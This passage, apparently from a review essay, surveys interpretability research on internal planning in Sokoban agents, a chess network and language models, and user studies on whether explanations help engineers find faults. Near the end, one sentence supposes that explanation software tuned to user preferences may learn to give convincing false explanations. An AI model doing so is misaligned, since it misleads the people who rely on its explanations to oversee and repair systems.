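| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The middle two rows show that a probe can predict well from activations that give researchers little control over the agent. Only interventions using the box probe had a strong effect. Many of their failures involved pushes that would have got a box stuck. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without causing an obvious dead end, the success rate rose to 82.5%. If they stopped intervening partway through a bad plan, the agent usually found a better one. A planner would do this, but the activations for the rest of the board may instead have pulled the agent back.

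### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then examined how the same kind of network produces its plan. Its memory consists of 96 grids, called channels, each with one number for every square of the board. The researchers found that 59 of them store paths. In a "box right" channel, for instance, a high number on a square means the agent will push a box right from there.

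The network builds a path in four stages:

1. It puts high numbers next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Its learned weights extend each path by a square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. They favour straight lines and turn mainly when the way ahead is blocked.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it.
4. Where two directions compete on one square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

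This gives an engineer something close to the description of a hand-written planner. It also answers part of the objection to probes, since the researchers could read the plan directly from the channels. Changing the box channels redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the best result with the box probe. Changing the channels for the agent's own movements worked in 53.2% of cases, up from 20.7% with the probe. These channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, which helps to explain why the success rate was lower than for boxes. The probes had also put weight on channels that merely tended to be active at the same time as the relevant ones.

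The researchers also erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. There are more path channels, but erasing a random 37 of them still caused a drop of 41.3%. The researchers found the same main mechanisms in four other networks they trained from different random seeds.

It is less clear whether this counts as search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the network does not generate several plans, estimate the value of each and choose the best. The later work found competing paths, but nothing that adds up the step penalties along each one. Each step in training reduced the agent's reward by 0.1, yet the numbers in the channels do not fall as a path gets longer. The agent prefers short routes because they are usually the first to connect a box with a target.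 An engineer who assumed that it compares total penalties could therefore mispredict its choice. The researchers used their knowledge of the mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

### Looking ahead in chess

The Sokoban network has only about 1.3 million parameters, and researchers chose it because it already seemed to plan. Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, is a less artificial case. Like AlphaZero, it combines tree search with a network that learns to predict the search's results. The network could make these predictions by recognising patterns on the board or by working out some of the future moves itself.

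Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network did not, since these were the likeliest to require looking ahead. The network keeps a separate set of activations for each square, so the researchers could test one square at a time with a method called activation patching:

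1. They ran the network on a puzzle.
2. They made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, and ran it again. They picked changes that affected Leela's choice of move but had little effect on the weaker network.
3. They repeated the first run but replaced the activations for one square with those from the second run.

If replacing a square's activations made the network give the right move a much lower probability, that square had held important information. In the tenth layer, the square where the player would move on the turn after this one had an unusually large effect. On average, replacing its activations was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing those of the most important other square would have lowered it only to about 37%. The activations for a future move therefore affected the choice of the present one, which we would not expect if the network only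 reacted to the current position.

The researchers also found a component that carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in it to zero had an effect large enough to cut a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A simple probe identified the player's move after next with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on an untrained network.

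These tests follow a single line of play, so they do not show that the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined 609 puzzles with two roughly equal first moves. Disturbing the square of a later move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move. Cruz also found weak traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both players' moves. The effects varied greatly with the type of position, and Cruz could not rule out that the network uses sophisticated pattern matching. An engineer may care less about that distinction than about how far ahead the network looks and in which positions.

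### Planning in language models

Language models can write out a plan before they act, but they may also plan without writing it down. Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for this hidden kind of planning. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word, and the same representation must cause it to write a suitable context first. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) proposes a similar test.

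The best-known example comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it replied with a line ending in "rabbit". A representation of the word "rabbit" was active before the model began writing that line. When they changed the planned word, the model changed the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

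Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same ability in the open Qwen-3 models. In one task, a model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", which requires it to anticipate the word "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the smallest models always chose "a". Switching off the representation of "accountant" made "an" less likely. The evidence from couplets was weaker. Changing the rhyme representation led the larger models to use the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it fit the new rhyme no better than the original words did.

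*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that a probe can find information a model doesn't use. Ma and Rui studied the line break between the two lines of a couplet, in models from three families with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. They then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B often switched to the new rhyme, 63% of the time in the best layer. The other two almost never did, because they went on using the last word of the first line. An engineer who relied on the probes would have concluded that all three models use a plan stored at the line break.

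Ma and Rui reached the same conclusion by steering the activations instead of replacing them. In *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues propose other simple tests and apply them to rhymes and question answering. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measures how much information a model's internal states share with its later output, which doesn't require probes. It finds that models retain information about tokens beyond the next one when a task requires it.

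Planning a rhyme requires looking only a few words ahead, so these studies don't show whether a language-model agent plans a long software task inside the network. They partly answer the objection that internal planning occurs only in small agents and board games. Bush and colleagues also report planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man and in a different kind of network playing Sokoban, but they leave open whether ordinary agents learn to plan in ordinary environments.

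### What an engineer can predict

Taufeeque and colleagues found that giving a Sokoban agent more computing time, by making it wait, helped most on levels with long solutions. It also helped on levels where the agent would otherwise push the first box into place too early (by about four steps on average) and block its own way. Six waiting steps raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%, but the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. The number of states that A* explored on a level did not predict how much waiting would help, so an engineer can't estimate the benefit by running an ordinary planner.

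The agent also sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. Most of these circles began in the first five steps of a level, and the agent's plan improved about 60% faster during them than at other times. When the researchers made the agent wait for six steps first, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. Increasing the step penalty to stop the circling might take away time the agent needs to plan, so letting it stand still would be a better fix.

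More time cannot fix every failure. When the researchers adapted the network to larger boards and tested it on long zigzag corridors, it solved every board up to 15 squares wide but failed on wider ones, however long it waited. The later work suggests that it failed because long paths fade before the network can complete them. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 made long paths more stable, and the agent then solved a level 40 squares wide, although it had trained only on boards 10 squares wide. Few explanations of a trained network have led to such a specific repair, though this result comes from a single level.

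Even a correct account of how a network plans can lead to a wrong prediction of what it will do. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the output stage of Leela's network to its earlier layers to see which move each would have chosen. They collected 8,648 puzzles, including some checkmates in two, in which an earlier layer had the right answer but the last layer chose another move. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found was still working, so an engineer who knew about it would have expected the network to solve these puzzles.

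About 87% of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues traced this to a preference for safe play in the late layers. When they weakened that preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. It also solved about a third of another set of puzzles that no layer had solved before, so weakening the preference must do more than uncover answers the network had already found.

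An engineer can use this result to predict that the network will go wrong in positions that call for a sacrifice. The full engine also finds the right moves when given enough tree search. Skipping the last layer would let the search find them sooner but make the engine worse at puzzles it already solves.

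## Do these explanations help engineers?

A correct account of the chess network's look-ahead still led to wrong predictions of its moves, so an explanation can be accurate without being useful. Researchers have to test an explanation on people to find out whether it is useful, and they measure several things.

| What researchers measure | Example with the two-route robot | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
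| Satisfaction | The engineer rates the explanation from 1 to 7 | A false explanation can get a high rating |
| Understanding | The engineer predicts which route the robot will take | The engineer may predict correctly without knowing how the robot chose |
| Task success | The engineer finds or repairs a fault | The result depends on which faults the researchers picked |
| Calibrated reliance | The engineer accepts the robot's good choices and overrides its bad ones | Researchers have to know which choices were bad |

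A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on another. An engineer could correctly predict that a robot will take the short route and still not know what to repair.

### Satisfied but wrong

The best evidence against relying on ratings comes from a study of data scientists. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 of them at a large technology company use one of two popular tools that chart how much each input contributes to a model's predictions. The model used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had prepared six common problems for the participants to notice. In one, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, which made the model's predictions jump at that age.

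On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Only four of the 11 questioned the jump at 38. One participant decided that it made sense, saying, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". The chart was accurate, and the participant took that as a reason to accept the fault.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants were just as confident that the explanations were reasonable as the people who saw the correct charts. They had less confidence in the model but were no less willing to deploy it. More experienced data scientists were less easily misled.

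The participants work with models like those in the study, which makes them much closer to engineers than the participants in most studies. However, these models classified one record at a time, while an agent's choices affect what it faces next, so the results may not apply exactly to agents. In the SameGame study of tree search, readers rated a deliberately wrong explanation as more useful than accurate search statistics.

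### Predicting an agent's next action

Asking people to predict an agent's actions is a stricter test of an explanation than asking whether it satisfies them, because researchers can mark predictions right or wrong. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) tested 124 people on a simple strategy game in which an agent repeatedly chose one of four objects to attack. Participants saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. A saliency map highlights the parts of the input that most affect the agent's value estimates. The researchers made these maps by changing one property of an object at a time, such as turning a friend into an enemy, and recording how much each estimate changed. Reward bars show how much each source of reward contributes to an estimate.

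After 14 decisions, participants described how the agent chose its targets. Only the group that saw both kinds of explanation did significantly better than the group that saw neither. However, it was not reliably better at predicting what the agent would do. On three of the 14 decisions, it was the least accurate group, and the group that saw no explanations was the most accurate. On one of these, a participant with no explanation correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while a participant who had seen both kinds tried to weigh several factors and guessed wrong.

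*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), an earlier report of the same study, contains further signs of overload. People who saw both explanations ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

The most relevant result for engineers concerns a flaw in the agent's values. The agent predicted large penalties for damaging its own side, even when it was about to attack an enemy. Only eight participants noticed this "paranoia". All eight had seen reward bars, and they made up roughly one in eight of the participants who had.

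The cause was the training algorithm, SARSA, which estimates the value of the policy the agent follows while it explores. During training the agent sometimes attacked its own side at random, and its value estimates still reflected those attacks after exploration stopped. A two-route robot that picked a route at random 10% of the time would have a smaller version of the same problem. SARSA would value its starting position at 5.9 instead of 6, because 5% of its trips would take the short route. Reward bars can help an engineer notice such a flaw, but explaining it also requires knowing how the agent explored and learned.

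Prediction scores are hard to compare between studies. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) analyses predictions from the four-choice game and from one with 144 possible actions. Random guesses would be right 25% of the time in the first game and less than 1% in the second.

People can also predict an agent's actions from their own knowledge of the game. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people predicted a Pacman agent's moves no better with saliency maps than with plain screenshots. The two groups were equal on average, but the results differed widely between situations. In one, 60% of the people with saliency maps predicted that Pacman would continue down, while 75% of those with screenshots predicted a left turn, nearly always because of a cherry on that side. The agent did not know the game's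 rules and had learned only to maximise its reward.

Choosing which situations to show people may matter more than highlighting parts of them. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (2021), Huber, Weitz and colleagues showed people short summaries of Pacman agents and asked them to compare the agents and describe their strategies. People did better when an algorithm picked situations where the choice of action mattered than when it picked situations likely to occur in play. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference in most cases.

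### Finding an agent's faults

Engineers usually want to find a fault rather than predict the next move. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) asked 65 people to look for problems in the search tree of an agent that played a version of StarCraft II. The tree showed the agent's predictions for five of the 20 actions it had considered and contained ten known bugs. Half were errors in predicting the next state, such as two new soldiers from a building that could produce only one per round. The others were errors in judging who would win. In one case, the agent estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for one action and 0.1% for a nearly identical one.

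Everyone saw the same tree, but about half the participants also followed a procedure called after-action review. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, adapted it from the debriefings that the US Army holds after training exercises:

1. A facilitator explains the rules and the agent's objective.
2. Before each decision or group of decisions, the reviewer writes down what should happen.
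3. After watching, the reviewer describes what did happen and why.
4. The reviewer proposes changes to the agent's decisions.
5. At the end, the reviewer sums up the lessons from all the decisions.

| | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten bugs found | 23% | 8% |
| Precision of the reports | 18% | 12% |

The review nearly tripled the share of bugs that people found. Khanna and colleagues also report that reviewers were almost six times as likely to find any particular bug, but that figure is an odds ratio, which makes the improvement sound larger. Reviewers spent more time on the task, answered more questions and could label the problems they found, so the experiment does not show which part of the procedure helped.

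This is still good evidence that an explanation works better with a procedure for using it. But the task was hard even with the review. People missed most of the bugs, even though the researchers had told them that the agent would lose, chosen decisions that contained bugs and exaggerated some bugs that were too subtle to notice. A team that followed up every report would have spent most of its time on false alarms and duplicates.

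The researchers themselves used a different method to find the bugs. After noticing some faults, they wrote scripts to search for similar cases that were objectively wrong, such as predictions that broke the rules of the game, and checked the results by hand. Engineers who can state a rule the agent's predictions must obey should probably do the same, and keep the slower review for faults that no rule covers.

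### Confidence and reliance

More information can make people more confident even when they are wrong. *Algorithmic transparency in path planning* (Zou and Borst, 2025) tested pictures of how two planners search. Theta\* is a variant of A\* that can cut across a grid at any angle, and Informed RRT\* grows a random tree in a region that shrinks as the path improves. The researchers suggest air traffic controllers as possible users, but the 40 participants were university staff and students without detailed knowledge of such algorithms.

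Each participant studied one planner and answered the same eight questions about it at five levels of detail. The most detailed level replayed the search step by step.

| Planner | Correct, least detail | Correct, most detail | Confidence, least detail | Confidence, most detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta\* | 32% | 54% | 58.5 out of 100 | 75.2 |
| Informed RRT\* | 47% | 63% | 57.3 | 72.8 |

Confidence also tended to rise for wrong answers. Some of the improvement in correct answers may come from practice, because everyone saw the levels in the same order.

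Zou and Borst had expected the random planner to be harder to understand, but participants found it easier. Some thought Theta\* was random because its search seemed to jump around the map. It was taking the state with the lowest f each time, but the picture did not make this rule clear. The picture also showed single points as grid squares, which misled other participants into changing correct answers to wrong ones. A short caption might have prevented both mistakes.

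To use an agent well, people have to know when not to trust it. An engineer with well-calibrated reliance would accept the five-simulation planner's choice of the safe route, but would run more simulations when it picks the short route after five lucky trips.

Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay (2023), in *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study*, tested whether 17 people directing a simulated car through a city would reject its wrong suggestions. After a first practice task, 30% of the car's suggestions were wrong, and the explanations for those gave an irrelevant reason, such as the radio station. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with written explanations than with saliency maps. They also preferred written explanations on average, but several people did worst with the type of explanation they liked best.

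The measure counts only the bad advice that people accepted, so someone who rejected every suggestion would get a perfect score. A full test of reliance would also count the good advice that people rejected. The researchers also wrote the explanations by hand and put a clue in every wrong one, so real software's mistakes may be harder to recognise.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

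None of these measures shows whether an explanation matches what the algorithm computed. Asking readers is not a reliable test, because the participants who saw Kaur and colleagues' rearranged charts could not tell whether they matched. A faithful explanation is also not guaranteed to help. Anderson and colleagues' reward bars showed the numbers that the agent added up to choose its actions, but they still placed a heavy mental load on readers. Researchers therefore have to test faithfulness separately, which they can do in several ways.

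One way to test an explanation method is to plant a known fault. A researcher could train one robot with a discount factor of 0.8 and another with a program that records every fall as an arrival. Both would take the short route. If the method reports only that each robot "prefers the shorter path", it has failed to distinguish the two faults. This test is easy to score, but a method that finds obvious faults may miss subtle ones.

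Another test is to alter the algorithm and see whether the explanation changes. Suppose the five-simulation planner picks the short route because it averaged 8, against 6 for the safe one. A researcher could replace the planner's rule with one that always picks the route with the fewest moves. The robot would still take the short route, but an explanation that still cited the averages would be false. A second check is to change something the planner ignores, such as the name of a route, and see whether the stated reason stays the same. This matters particularly for a language model, which might treat the word "safe" as evidence. Failing either check is a good reason to distrust an explanation, but passing both does not prove that it is faithful. Huber and colleagues ran sanity checks on their saliency maps as well as testing them on people.

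When a language model writes an account of an agent's log, a program can also check each statement against the log. Suppose all five simulated trips on the short route succeeded:

| Statement in the account | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| The planner simulated the short route five times | Correct |
| The route's average return was 8 | Correct |
| The robot fell on one of the five trips | Wrong, because the log contains no falls |
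| The short route is therefore safe | The log cannot settle this |

A check like this would have caught the conflicting risk rates in the FrozenLake explanation. It cannot assess inferences such as the last statement, and it would miss omissions, such as an average given without the number of simulations it is based on.

Some participants in Khanna and colleagues' study checked numbers by hand, and one noticed that the totals implied nine soldiers while the display showed six. Participants who labelled problems in terms of counting or calculation tended to find more bugs, with a correlation of 0.50.

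### Few of the participants were engineers

| Study | Participants |
|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | 124 people, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course |
| Khanna and colleagues | 65 strategy-game players who had never taken a class in AI or machine learning |
| Zou and Borst | 40 university staff and students without detailed knowledge of path planning |
| Tambwekar and colleagues | 17 people with a small to medium amount of computer science experience |
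| Kaur and colleagues | 11 data scientists, then 197 people with experience of machine learning |

Researchers often exclude experts deliberately. Zou and Borst did so because they wanted to know what people could learn from the pictures alone, and experts would have already known some of the answers. This suited their question but leaves little evidence about engineers. Engineers might understand reward bars or a search tree better because they know what the numbers mean. They might also be quicker to invent a technical reason for a strange result, as some of the roboticists did when explaining poor paths. The surveys of constraint programmers and roboticists recruited technical people, but they collected opinions and did not test whether an explanation led to a successful repair.

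Recruiting enough engineers is also harder. Suppose 40% of engineers could find a certain fault from the logs alone and 70% could with an explanation. If each engineer examined one fault, a study would need about 84 engineers to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Giving each engineer several faults would reduce the number of engineers needed but take more of their time.

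### Fitting the user or sharing a benchmark

Tambwekar and colleagues want software to fit its explanations to each person, since the form that works best on average is not the best for everyone. Anderson and colleagues found that needs also vary with the situation. On four of the 14 decisions in their study, at least 75% of the people who saw no explanation correctly predicted what the agent would do, so the researchers suggest providing explanations on demand. Engineers' needs also depend on the job. Someone setting the number of simulations needs visit counts, while someone correcting a reward needs the value broken down by source.

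Rachum and colleagues propose their set of broken agents as a common benchmark, and Gyevnar and Towers call for standard tests based on what people do rather than what they report. Each study now uses its own game, faults and scoring, so nobody can tell whether reward bars are better than a search tree. Khanna and colleagues had to devise their own formulas for the share of bugs found and the precision of reports, and they warn against precise comparisons with other work. Fitting explanations to users is also risky, because software that learns which explanations a person likes may learn to provide convincing false ones.

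Developers may tune their explanation methods to the faults in a benchmark. A score based on repairs also depends on who makes the repair, because an expert might fix an agent despite a useless explanation.

A shared benchmark is a good way to test an explanation's faithfulness, because whether it matches the computation does not depend on who reads it. Whether it helps does depend on the reader and the job, so an engineering team could use a benchmark to rule out unfaithful methods, then test the remaining ones on its own engineers with faults from its own systems. The comparison group should have the ordinary logs, because engineers already use those and an explanation is worth adding only if it helps them do better than with the logs alone.
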